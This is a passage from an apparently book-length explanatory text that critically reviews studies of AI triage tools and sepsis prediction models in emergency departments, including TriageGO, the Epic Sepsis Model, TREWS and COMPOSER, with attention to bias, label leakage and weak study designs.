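In 2025, Andrew Taylor, Scott Levin, Jeremiah Hinson and colleagues published a study in *NEJM AI* of TriageGO, software that recommends a triage level and was used at three emergency departments in the north-eastern United States. According to *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026), the software uses the patient's age and sex, how they arrived, five vital signs, the main complaint and active medical problems. The nurse already collects this information or it is already in the patient's record.

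The model is a random forest, which grows many decision trees on different random samples of past visits and averages their predictions. It estimates the probabilities of critical care (admission to intensive care or death in hospital), emergency surgery within 12 hours of the disposition, and any admission. If the probability of critical care or surgery passes a threshold, the software recommends level 1 or 2. Otherwise it chooses between levels 3, 4 and 5 based on the probability of admission. The lower levels therefore have a somewhat different meaning than in the original index, which separates them by how many resources the nurse expects the patient to use.

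The nurse sees the recommended level within seconds, with a few plain-language reasons for it. The reasons come from Shapley values, a method that calculates how much each input raised or lowered the prediction. The nurse then records whether they agree and assigns the final level themselves. For the 68-year-old woman, the software would have her age, breathing rate and complaint of weakness, but not the observation that she looked grey.

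The researchers compared the six months before each department began using the software with the six months after. The table uses the counts that Levin and colleagues report.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 83,404 | 91,244 |
| Levels 1 and 2 | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| Level 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| Levels 4 and 5 | 23.9% | 35.4% |
| Median stay | 311 minutes | 292 minutes |

The main change was a move out of level 3, the large middle group. A patient who moves from level 3 to level 4 may get home sooner despite being rated less urgent, because departments often send patients at levels 4 and 5 to a fast-track area where staff treat them quickly.

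Nurses also became better at identifying the patients who would need critical care, according to *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), a news article that quotes the study at length. They placed a slightly smaller share of all patients in the top two levels, which counts in the software's favour because they could have caught more of the critically ill simply by rating more people urgent. The sickest patients waited over two hours less to move to critical care.

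### Other explanations for the improvement

A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the software's effect from the effects of anything else that changed at the same time. The three departments started using it on different dates between 19 May 2021 and 4 April 2023, so a single event is less likely to have distorted all three results. But the first and last departments started in spring, so their "before" periods covered the winter and their "after" periods covered the summer. Winter brings influenza and fuller wards, and in early 2021 it also brought COVID-19. After adjusting for other differences, Levin and colleagues attribute 15.6 of the 19 minutes saved to the software, but they acknowledge that unmeasured differences may remain.

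The mix of patients may have changed as well. The number of patients in levels 1 and 2 stayed at about 22,700, so their share fell only because more people came. If most of the 7,840 additional visits were for minor problems, they could account for well over half of the increase in levels 4 and 5, even if nurses had sorted patients as before. But the extra visits could not explain why the number of level 3 patients fell by about 4,500, so the software probably did change how nurses sorted people.

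Levin and colleagues argue that shorter stays made room for the extra visits. In their own economic model, though, a 5% shorter stay makes room for only about 5% more patients, and visits rose by 9.6%. An obvious possible explanation for the rest is that patients were returning to hospitals after the pandemic.

This matters because the financial case for the software depends on the extra visits. Revenue rose by $15.4 million, of which $12.6 million was additional margin if most of a department's costs are fixed, or $0.9 million if costs rise with every visit. Levin and Hinson are entitled to royalties from the technology and work for a subsidiary of Danaher, which funded the economic study and owns the company that sells the software.

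The measure of critical illness is also partly circular. Doctors decide who goes to intensive care, and a patient triaged to level 2 gets earlier attention and more monitoring, which could make admission there more likely. The researchers did not follow patients after they left the department, so nobody knows whether more survived or recovered. A trial that switched the software on and off at random, by week or by department, would remove most of the doubts about timing.

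Nurses who usually agreed with the software generally did better than the software alone, while those who seldom agreed did worse. Taylor and colleagues caution that the first group may have been better nurses. Skill also partly explains the agreement, since anyone who is usually right will usually agree with software that is usually right. But to do better than the software, these nurses must have chosen well when to disagree with it. The Swedish dispatchers in the MADLAD trial, by contrast, became less accurate when they overrode a score. One plausible reason for the difference is that the nurses could see the patient.

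### Nurses against a model in New York

If nurses notice things that are missing from the data, adding their opinion to a model's prediction should make it more accurate. Nover, Bai and colleagues (2025) tested this at six hospitals in the Mount Sinai system in *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions*. In September and October 2024, 574 nurses answered yes or no at the end of triage to whether the patient would be admitted, covering 46,912 visits. The model was trained on 1.8 million earlier visits. It combined gradient boosting, the method used in MADLAD, with a language-processing program that analysed the triage notes.

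The nurses were right about whether a patient would be admitted 81.6% of the time, and the model 85.4%. Accuracy is a poor guide here because the published figures imply that only about a fifth of the patients were admitted, so answering "no" every time would have been right in about 80% of cases. Sensitivity and specificity are more informative. The nurses correctly identified 64.8% of the patients who were admitted and 85.7% of those who were not. The model correctly identified 70.8% of those admitted, and its specificity works out at about 89%.

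In every 1,000 visits, the nurses would correctly predict about 130 of the 200 admissions and wrongly predict 114 others. The model would correctly predict about 142 and wrongly predict 88. A different threshold cannot explain this result, because the model both missed fewer admissions and wrongly predicted fewer.

Adding the nurses' answers did not make the model more accurate. The model was already using much of their judgement, so this result does not show that their judgement was worthless. Its inputs included the notes the nurses had just written, and DHInsights' *AI outperforms nurses at predicting ER admissions in Mount Sinai study* (2025) lists acuity among its strongest predictors, along with age and past admissions. If acuity means the triage level, as it normally would, the model was using the nurse's own assessment of urgency. The researchers suggest another reason for the lack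 of improvement, which is that a yes or no does not show how sure the nurse was. Asking nurses for a probability, or a note of what worried them, would have been a fairer test.

Needing admission is also different from needing urgent treatment. The man with the broken hip would almost certainly need a bed but could wait for it, while a woman with a severe allergic reaction needs treatment within minutes and may go home the same evening. The model is better suited to reserving beds early, which is what Mount Sinai wanted it for. It ran in the background during the study and did not affect anyone's care.

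### Ranking patients and choosing a threshold

These results are consistent with a meta-analysis of 27 studies of triage technology (Ashour and El-Banna, 2026). Four of the studies tested models that predict critical illness or deterioration in adults, with a pooled AUROC of 0.874. Results varied enough between studies that a new one could be expected to find an AUROC anywhere from 0.803 to 0.922. In studies that compared a model directly with conventional triage, the model's AUROC was 0.065 to 0.120 higher.

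Even when a model ranks patients well, someone still has to decide how far down the ranking to set the threshold. Suppose a model has the pooled AUROC, 200 of 10,000 visitors are critically ill, and the scores of the critically ill and of everyone else form two bell curves of equal width. Three possible thresholds would give roughly these results.

| Threshold | Critically ill, flagged | Critically ill, missed | Others flagged |
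|---|---|---|---|
| High | 120 | 80 | 840 |
| Middle | 160 | 40 | 2,140 |
| Low | 180 | 20 | 3,600 |

All three rows have the same AUROC. Moving from the high threshold to the middle one adds about 32 false alarms for each additional sick patient found, and moving from the middle one to the low one adds about 73. Whether finding those patients justifies the false alarms depends on how much harm a delay does and how many beds are free. As Ashour and El-Banna point out, a higher AUROC therefore doesn't show that a model is better than nurses at the threshold nurses use.

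Compared with conventional triage, models might miss 12 to 38 fewer critically ill patients per 10,000 visits but raise 45 to 120 more false alarms. That would be a very good trade-off, but these figures are projections based on assumptions about thresholds and how common critical illness is, and no department has observed such results.

### Language models as triage nurses

A general-purpose language model can assign a triage level without training on a hospital's own records. *Emergency Department Packed to the Gills?* (Berthold, 2024) describes an early test in which researchers at the University of California, San Francisco gave GPT-4 the notes of two patients at a time and asked which was more urgent. GPT-4 chose correctly in 88% of a sample of pairs, compared with 86% for a physician.

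Assigning one of five levels to a single patient is harder. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the details of 39,375 patients from a hospital in Thessaloniki and compared their answers with the levels physicians had assigned. They measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, with larger disagreements penalised more. DeepSeek v3.1 scored highest, at 0.467, and the fast version of GPT-5 scored lowest, at 0.176.

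The models also erred in different directions when predicting admission. Qwen 3 wrongly predicted admission far more often than it missed one, while the slower, reasoning version of GPT-5 tended to err towards predicting discharge. A hospital that replaced one model with another could therefore change its effective threshold for admission without anyone deciding to.

All seven models date from 2025 and have since been replaced by newer ones, so the scores are weak evidence of what current systems can do. A more lasting weakness is that the physicians' levels were the standard, so a model was marked wrong when it was right and the physician was not. This matters if doctors in Thessaloniki make errors at anything like the rate of the nurses in the Kaiser audit. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* has the same problem. It reports that ChatGPT 4o matched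 the physicians' level for 76.1% of children, nurses for 53.1% and Grok 3 for 47.0%. The nurses may have been less accurate than ChatGPT, or the physicians and ChatGPT may have shared tendencies that the nurses did not.

These tests also give the model a finished summary, although much of a triage nurse's skill is in choosing what to ask. *ELICITED* proposes testing models on the interview, so they must choose their questions before they assign a level.

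### What the patient's history adds

Nurses at triage seldom have time to read old records, and this seems to harm some patients. In the Kaiser audit, under-triage was 30% more common among patients taking high-risk medicines and 37% more common among those who had recently been in intensive care, information that was already in their charts. Dana Sax, who led the audit, said in Relias Media's *Ongoing Education, Outcomes-Focused Reviews Remain Key to Lasting Gains in Triage Accuracy* that she would expect fewer errors, and perhaps fairer decisions, if triage staff saw this kind of information. Software can find it in a second, which may be the most useful thing it can do for a nurse who has three minutes per patient.

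The same chart holds other people's opinions of the patient. In *Outcome-grounded effect of clinically stigmatizing information*, which *npj Digital Medicine* published in 2026, Philip Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas tested how these opinions affect language models, using real records from Stanford and from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. According to UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026), the researchers paired patients who had looked equally ill on arrival and asked three openly available models which patient was more likely to deteriorate and should go first. Given only neutral clinical facts, all three models chose the higher-risk patient at a rate well above chance.

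The researchers then added a single detail to the summary of the patient who had got worse and checked whether the model's choice changed. They tried 18 kinds of detail in 221,556 comparisons. *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) reports that describing the patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department did harm in every model and at both hospitals, turning the choice against the sicker patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons. A history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. Adding the patient's race, language or insurance status caused no consistent harm.

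Stigmatising wording did more damage than neutral wording in every case, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Wording alone probably does not explain the difference, because the published examples include a pair, "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" and "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today", that describes different clinical situations. If anything, this makes the result more troubling, because someone who injected heroin today is at risk of an overdose and serious infection, so the second description should move a patient up the queue.

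The figures of 9.4% and 9.5% are the worst results among several models and are not estimates of the rate of harm in a real waiting room. The researchers attached the detail only to the patient who deteriorated, so lowering that patient's priority always counted as an error. In practice, many frequent visitors are not about to deteriorate, and lowering their priority would sometimes happen to be right. The experiment shows that a fact with little bearing on today's illness can outweigh the vital signs, and that the effect depends heavily on the model. Jarrett advises testing each tool against the outcomes of past patients before using it.

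The result on race was reassuring, but a patient's sex can change a model's triage recommendation. Wong (2026), in *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, gave three models an identical description of headache, blurred vision and morning nausea and changed only the patient's age and sex. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent young men to the emergency department in 96.7% of runs and young women in 6.7%. The figures were 66.7% and 6.7% for GPT-5.4-mini, and 23.3% and zero for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The difference disappeared when the patient was 65.

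The models attributed the women's symptoms to idiopathic intracranial hypertension, a build-up of pressure around the brain that mostly affects women of childbearing age, but still considered a tumour for the men. That is defensible as a guess at the most likely cause, but it is a mistake in triage, because urgency depends on the worst condition the symptoms could plausibly indicate, and a young woman can also have a brain tumour. Wong repeated one case many times, so the size of the gap may differ for other complaints.

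### The same bias in staff

In the Kaiser audit, nurses under-triaged Black patients about 19% more often than White patients, and Black men 41% more often than White women. Under-triage affected 3.3% of visits overall, so the larger gap amounts to slightly more than one extra patient per hundred. UT Southwestern and Alexander both note that staff also tend to take "frequent flyers" and psychiatric patients less seriously, and Jarrett's team found the same pattern in the models.

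The two groups of figures measure different things, so comparing them does not show who is more biased. The audit covered real patients, whose race is associated with where they live, which hospital they use and how staff have described them before. Jarrett's team changed one line in a summary and held everything else constant. For a direct comparison, researchers would need to give nurses the same pairs of altered summaries.

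The two biases would also combine once a department used such a model. A nurse who is tired of a patient may start the note with the number of times he has come in this year. The model then ranks him lower based on the note, and the nurse sees what looks like a second opinion that agrees with the first.

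## Warning of sepsis from the electronic record

Sepsis is a reaction to infection so severe that the patient's organs begin to fail. About 48.9 million people worldwide develop it each year and about 11 million of them die, according to Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues' *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (2024). Antibiotics, intravenous fluids and removal of the source of the infection, such as an abscess, work better when started early.

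The weak, slightly breathless woman of 68 may have sepsis. Her pulse of 96 and breathing rate of 22 are two of the four signs in an older screening rule, under which two were enough to raise suspicion. But heart failure, a clot in the lung or a bad fright can produce the same readings. Her lack of fever offers little reassurance, because older people with sepsis often have none. Tom Valley, an intensive care doctor quoted in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), says the symptoms are so vague that it is hard to tell which patients with an infection can go home with antibiotics and which may need intensive care.

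Software could help warn of sepsis because blood results and vital signs reach the record hour by hour, and an emergency physician looking after 15 or 20 patients cannot keep rereading every chart. Kahneman and Klein expected algorithms to do well at this kind of continuous monitoring.

### Three definitions of sepsis

No single test shows whether a patient has sepsis, so developers have to identify cases from the record. Most researchers use the Sepsis-3 definition, which requires suspected infection and a worsening of at least two points on a scale of organ function. A computer cannot observe suspicion, so developers infer it from orders for antibiotics and cultures (tests that try to grow bacteria from blood or another fluid). US hospitals report their quality of care under a different definition, SEP-1, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counts cases under a third.

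Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran one model silently on 198,494 visits to nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system and scored it against all three definitions of sepsis.

| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | CDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 5,832 | 2,366 | 3,881 |
| Median time from arrival to onset | 4.1 hours | 5.8 hours | 1.7 hours |
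| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |

The patients and the software were the same in every column, so a vendor reporting 0.94 and a critic reporting 0.85 could both be right.

The time of onset is as uncertain as the diagnosis. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts of eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average they chose a time 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. A model that predicted that onset four hours ahead would still give its warning three hours after the clinicians' average time. Clinicians may treat sooner when reading a tidy account than they would in a crowded department, but a gap that size suggests that many models are trained to predict the wrong time.

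Because Sepsis-3 uses treatment to define the disease, it also does not count a case if every doctor misses it and the patient never gets antibiotics. If a model flagged that patient, the alert counts against the model as a false alarm.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems sells the electronic record used for more than half of US patients, and its sepsis model came with it. The company built the first version from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model was a penalised logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts from the record and keeps the weights small so that chance patterns in the training data have less influence. It scored each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes. Epic suggested an alert threshold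 between 5 and 8, and the University of Michigan's hospital chose 6.

In 2021, researchers at Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63. Scores reached the alert threshold in 6,971 stays, yet the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and NEJM Journal Watch put the positive predictive value of an alert at 12%. Many of the patients with sepsis whom the model identified were already being treated. Only 183 of the patients it flagged had sepsis and had not received timely antibiotics, or about one for every 38 stays with an alert.

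Epic disputed the result, partly over definitions. One of the Michigan researchers said in the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that the company's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which the researchers considered too imprecise to identify sepsis or its onset.

But definitions cannot explain everything. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) tested the same version in two county emergency departments in Texas. The model had a sensitivity of 14.7%, a positive predictive value of 7.6% and a median warning time of zero minutes.

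### Clues that clinicians created

Suppose a doctor sees a patient at 2 pm, suspects sepsis, and orders a blood culture and antibiotics at 2.10. At 2.20 the model recalculates its score, and the antibiotic order now in the record pushes it past the threshold. At 3 pm a blood result completes the formal definition of sepsis. Measured against that definition, the model gave 40 minutes' warning, but the doctor had already suspected sepsis 20 minutes before the score crossed the threshold.

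Researchers call this label leakage, and the first Epic model was exposed to it because antibiotics were one of its predictors. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured the leakage's effect in 77,582 stays at Michigan. They calculated the model's accuracy three times, each time discarding more of the later scores.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
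|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any order suggesting treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The last row is the one that matters to a clinician, and its AUROC of 0.47 is no better than chance. Validations usually stop at the middle row, which is not enough because in 84.8% of the stays with sepsis, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the definition.

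Some of the fall may come from the method. Kamran and colleagues used each patient's highest score in the period they examined, so a patient whose doctor ordered antibiotics after two hours had fewer chances to reach a high score than someone watched for four days without such an order. The record also contained less information early on. Neither effect gives a hospital reason to think that the model was finding patients its doctors had overlooked.

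### The revised model and its false alarms

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses gradient boosting, the method behind the Swedish dispatch score, and each hospital can tune it on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version, which ran in the background on the same patients. When they counted only scores from before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, a culture or lactate (a blood test doctors often order when they suspect sepsis), the new version's AUROC still ranged from 0.80 to 0.90. For the patients it caught, the model was ahead of the clinicians by a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours, depending on the site.

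The revision seems to have fixed most of the leakage. Dutta and colleagues found a larger fall, from 0.89 to 0.75, when they kept only scores from before the first lactate order. But precision rose, which suggests that the comparison involved sicker patients, among whom sepsis is harder to pick out.

Patients who arrive already septic still depend on the triage nurse. The model's scores are unreliable in the first hour if a blood count is not yet available, so Epic advises ignoring them. Wong and colleagues therefore had to leave out between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

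Accuracy per patient also overstates how well a model performs in use if it makes a prediction every 15 minutes. The usual method takes the highest score from the patient's whole stay, so a single high score at any time before onset counts as a success. A nurse, however, has to judge the current score. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that the revised model's AUROC was 0.86 per patient but only 0.62 per prediction.

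In Wong and colleagues' study, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis when the threshold was set to catch 60% of cases. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 individual alerts for each case that began within the next 12 hours. Low predictive value is expected when a condition is rare. False alarms waste time, and staff who meet them all day start to dismiss alerts without reading them, which is known as alert fatigue. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for eight hours, which greatly reduces the number of alerts but does not make the remaining ones more likely to be right.

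By August 2025 the new version was running in 731 hospitals, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the old one. Wong and colleagues did not study whether either version saves lives.

### TREWS and prompt confirmation

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University built the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) from five years of records at three hospitals. It combines the patient's history with changes in vital signs and test results over time. It accounts for chronic conditions that can look like sepsis in the data, such as kidney disease that keeps one blood result abnormal. When an alert appears, the doctor opens a page that lists the measurements behind it, with the most influential ones starred. The doctor then confirms sepsis, dismisses the alert or pauses it until more is known.

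*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports that TREWS raised 31,591 alerts in 469,419 encounters at five hospitals. Doctors or other providers entered an evaluation for 89% of them, 73% within three hours. The system caught 82% of sepsis cases, and providers confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated. The 38% is based on clinicians' judgement after seeing the alert, so it isn't directly comparable with the Epic model's predictive value.

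The evidence on deaths comes from the same five hospitals, where TREWS monitored 590,736 patients. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026) describes an analysis of 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system flagged before they received antibiotics. The analysis compared patients whose alert a provider confirmed within three hours with those whose alert nobody confirmed in that time. After adjustment for severity of illness, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower in the group with prompt confirmation.

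The study did not randomise patients, although some later articles call it a trial. All 6,877 patients had an alert, and the study compared quick responses with slow ones. The difference shows the benefit of TREWS only if the quick responders would have been slow without it.

For example, a man of 50 might have a fever, a cough and a white patch on his chest X-ray. His doctor already suspects sepsis when the alert appears, confirms it in seconds and gives the antibiotics he would have given anyway. Another patient, a woman with cancer, is confused but has no fever. Her doctor isn't convinced and leaves the alert open. If she dies, her death will be linked to slow confirmation, although her illness was harder to recognise and perhaps harder to treat. Statistical adjustment can account for differences in blood pressure and test results, but not for what each doctor saw at the bedside, because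 nobody recorded it. If clinical intuition has any value, it will affect how quickly doctors respond and also help predict who dies, so it could produce this result.

The bias could also run the other way, because doctors may respond fastest to the patients who look worst. The benefit of prompt treatment would then be larger than 3.3 points. The study provides fairly good evidence that flagged patients did better when someone responded quickly, but it does not show how many of those quick responses the alert caused. Randomly hiding some of the alerts, as the Copenhagen cardiac-arrest trial did, would have shown this.

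### COMPOSER and unfamiliar patients

COMPOSER, from the University of California San Diego, is a neural network that predicts every hour whether a patient will develop sepsis within the next four hours. It uses vital signs, laboratory results, age, sex, other illnesses and medicines. The team set the alert threshold to catch 80% of cases. In earlier work, about a fifth of the alerts at that threshold were correct.

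COMPOSER is unusual because it sometimes gives no answer. Most models produce a score for any data they receive, including nonsense. If someone types a temperature of 98.6 into a field meant for Celsius, an ordinary model will calculate a score as if the reading were real. Scores may also mislead when a patient is unlike anyone in the training data, because they are then extrapolations but look the same on the screen as well-founded scores. COMPOSER first uses a technique called conformal prediction to measure how closely a new record resembles those it was trained on. If the resemblance is too weak, it labels the case "indeterminate" and raises no alert. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues designed it this way to cut false alarms caused by wrong entries, missing data and changes in the patients a hospital sees (*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*,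 2021). Boussina and colleagues put the reduction in false alarms at 75%.

The drawback is that indeterminate patients get no warning. People with rare conditions or unusual treatments are probably over-represented in this group, and some of them are at high risk of infection. Staff would need to understand that the absence of an alert can mean either "low risk" or "indeterminate".

### Did COMPOSER reduce deaths?

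COMPOSER came into use in two San Diego emergency departments on 7 December 2022. Boussina and colleagues compared the 5,065 patients with sepsis in the 705 days before that date with the 1,152 in the 145 days after it. In-hospital mortality afterwards was 9.5%, compared with the 11.4% their statistical model predicted without the alerts. The model allowed for season, COVID-19, the patients' condition and how busy the departments were. The difference of 1.9 percentage points corresponds to 22 fewer deaths than predicted over the 145 days.

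However, actual mortality before the alerts was 10.3%, so the observed fall was only 0.8 percentage points. The rest of the claimed benefit is a rise that the model predicted but that did not happen. Predicting a rise was reasonable, since the later period ran from December to April and sepsis kills more people in winter. But the model was based on only two earlier winters, both with large waves of COVID-19, so it may have overestimated mortality in an ordinary winter and therefore the number of lives saved.

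The number of recorded cases also rose, from about 7.2 a day to 7.9. An alert can contribute to such a rise because the study's definition of sepsis required a blood culture and at least four days of antibiotics, and alerts prompt clinicians to order both. If the additional patients had milder infections, the death rate would fall even if the alert saved no one. At the extreme, if none of the additional patients died, this alone would lower mortality from 10.3% to 9.3%. The two groups were almost identical in age, organ function and lactate, so an effect close to that size is unlikely, but a smaller one is hard to exclude.

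Treatment improved modestly. The share of patients who received all the recommended tests and treatments was 53.4%, against a predicted 48.4%, and the share who received antibiotics on time was 84.6%, against a predicted 82.8%. If the second increase applied to all 1,152 patients, about 21 more people would have received antibiotics on time, and it is hard to believe that this saved the lives of nearly all of them. Earlier doses within the permitted period and better use of fluids may also have helped. The fall in mortality was statistically significant at only one of the two sites, the hospital that serves many poorer patients. Alerts may matter more there, or the difference between the sites may be due to chance.

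Boussina and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot establish cause. They also did not examine what happened to patients who triggered an alert but did not have sepsis, some of whom may have received unnecessary antibiotics.

### A language model that reads the notes

Most sepsis models don't use the notes, where a nurse may have written that the patient's leg is red and hot or that he stopped drinking three days ago. Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *Development and Prospective Implementation of a Large Language Model based System*, added a language model to COMPOSER to use this information. If COMPOSER's risk score is above 0.75, the alert goes out as before. If it is between 0.5 and 0.75, where the score alone is a poor guide, the language model extracts symptoms and signs from the notes, and the system weighs sepsis against conditions that resemble it. The published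 version lists 19 conditions in all, including heart failure, a clot in the lung and alcohol withdrawal.

On 1,746 past emergency visits, adding the language model to COMPOSER raised the positive predictive value from 22.6% to 52.9%, while sensitivity barely changed, from 72.9% to 72.1%. In a 20-bed unit, false alarms would fall from about 18 a day to about 4. Results were similar when the team ran the system on 754 new visits in May and June 2024. The language model did much worse when it read the notes without COMPOSER's score, with a sensitivity of 34.4%. It was Mixtral 8x7B, an open model that many later ones have outperformed, so that figure is probably out of date.

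The predictive value looks far better than the Epic model's, partly because sepsis was more common among these patients. Between 16% and 19% of these patients had sepsis, compared with 2% to 7% at the hospitals Wong and colleagues studied. Some of the false alarms may still have been useful. Two clinicians from the research team reviewed 50 of them and agreed that 31 of the patients had a suspected bacterial infection when the alert went out.

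Notes can also reintroduce leakage in a new form. A doctor who suspects sepsis writes down the suspicion and the findings behind it, and a language model reading the chart ten minutes later can use that reasoning. The San Diego team did not report accuracy for the period before clinicians first suspected infection. They did test the model on patients for whom doctors had already ordered a culture and antibiotics, and its predictive value in that group reached 80%. That could help a doctor decide whether a known infection is turning into sepsis, but this is a different use from early warning.

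### Randomised trials

At least two trials have randomised emergency patients to care with or without a sepsis alert. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes an American one, in which 285 patients with sepsis had an alert that also notified a pharmacist and 313 had standard care. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alert and 3.0 hours without it. Patients in the alert group spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 for those who had standard care.

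The alert in that trial came from the original Epic model, which had performed badly at Michigan. It could still have sped up treatment, even when the doctor already suspected sepsis, because a pharmacist who learns that a patient may have sepsis can prepare the antibiotic and ask the doctor about it. The trial took place at a single centre and cannot separate the effect of the score from that of the pharmacist.

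The other trial, at a Thai hospital, assigned clusters of patients to an alert from a machine-learning model or to usual care. Among those with sepsis, 68.4% received antibiotics within an hour with the alert and 60.1% without it. The median time to antibiotics was 46 minutes with the alert and 50 minutes in usual care. *Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* (2025) reports that this difference in medians was not statistically significant. Usual care was already fast, so the alert could do little to shorten the delay.

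Boussina and colleagues also cite a randomised trial on wards and in intensive care in which an alert reduced deaths, but the trial had only 142 patients. Such trials are a small part of the literature. Of 11 studies of emergency sepsis warnings in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025), only three examined patient outcomes as well as accuracy.

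### What staff did with the alerts

Henry and colleagues interviewed 13 doctors and 7 nurses at a 285-bed hospital that had used TREWS for at least six months. The clinicians saw it as a "second pair of eyes" rather than a rival, and said it drew attention to a patient or a change they might have missed while dealing with other information. Emergency staff used it to decide whom to see next. The doctors said they followed their own judgement when they disagreed with it, and several stressed that it lacked information about signs visible only to someone in the room.

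None of the clinicians fully understood how the TREWS model worked, and some wrongly believed that it checked each measurement against a fixed limit, as the hospital's previous alert had done. This did not bother them much. They trusted TREWS because they had watched it perform on their own patients, respected colleagues recommended it, and the developers answered questions and made changes when asked. They had stopped trusting the old alert because it prompted them to repeat a lactate test every time they opened the chart, even after they had recorded that the patient did not have sepsis.

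One of the changes doctors asked for was a way to check an alert against something they could observe, so the developers made TREWS wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting. This made the alerts more believable but also later. Early warning is awkward in practice because the alerts that leave the most time for treatment come before any sign, when the doctor at the bedside can't tell them from false alarms.

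San Diego sent its alerts to nurses, who open charts more often than doctors do. The nurse could report no suspected infection, say that treatment was already under way, or notify the doctor at once. Each nurse received an average of 1.65 alerts a month. Nurses left about 6% of alerts unanswered and chose to notify the doctor in roughly 55% of cases. Boussina and colleagues estimate that a typical 80-year-old man with sepsis received antibiotics 7.7 hours after triage if the nurse notified the doctor, and 14.5 hours after if the nurse reported no suspected infection. Patients with obvious infections would have been treated sooner anyway, so the nurse's decision explains only part of the gap. All the patients in that analysis turned out to have sepsis, so every answer of "no infection suspected" was a mistake, and each one silenced the alert for eight hours. Boussina and colleagues do not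 report how often nurses were right to dismiss an alert and spared someone needless treatment.

Duke University Hospital sent its alerts to nurses on the rapid response team instead of to the busiest staff. Its system, Sepsis Watch, updates a deep-learning risk score every hour and checks every five minutes whether a patient meets the criteria for sepsis. The nurses watched the resulting list and telephoned the emergency physician about patients at high risk. They could read the chart before calling, and the physician could tell them what the patient looked like. This was feasible because the system flagged few patients. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* (2025) reports that in a six-month pilot, about 14 patients a day met the criteria and 7 were at high risk. The review credits Sepsis Watch with improving treatment, but the compliance figures it gives,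 such as 62% of patients receiving antibiotics within three hours, describe care before the system started.

Some of the clinicians interviewed by Henry and colleagues worried that others would stop assessing patients and wait for instructions from the software. Others feared that regulators would require clinicians to follow the alerts. When asked what would persuade them to treat a patient who did not yet look ill, they mentioned evidence from clinical trials, or the experience of dismissing an alert and later learning that the patient had sepsis. A hospital could provide that experience quite cheaply by telling doctors what happened to the patients whose alerts they dismissed.

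## Recognising a heart attack from the ECG and blood tests

Heart attacks are easier to confirm than sepsis. Most begin when a fatty deposit in the wall of a coronary artery ruptures and a clot forms on it, cutting off blood to part of the heart muscle. A cardiologist can look for the blockage with an angiogram, which involves passing a fine tube into the arteries and injecting dye to show on an X-ray where the flow stops. Developers can learn what was wrong much more reliably from an angiogram than from an order for antibiotics. The cardiologist can also reopen the artery with a balloon during the same procedure. An emergency physician has to decide who needs that procedure at once, relying mainly on the ECG and blood tests.

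### What the two tests measure

A wave of electrical activity sets off each heartbeat. An ECG machine detects it through electrodes on the chest and limbs and draws it from 12 angles, called leads. Each beat appears as a small bump, a sharp spike and a broader hump called the T wave. The ST segment, between the spike and the T wave, is normally level with the baseline. When a heart artery closes completely, the segment often rises in the leads that face the muscle it supplies.

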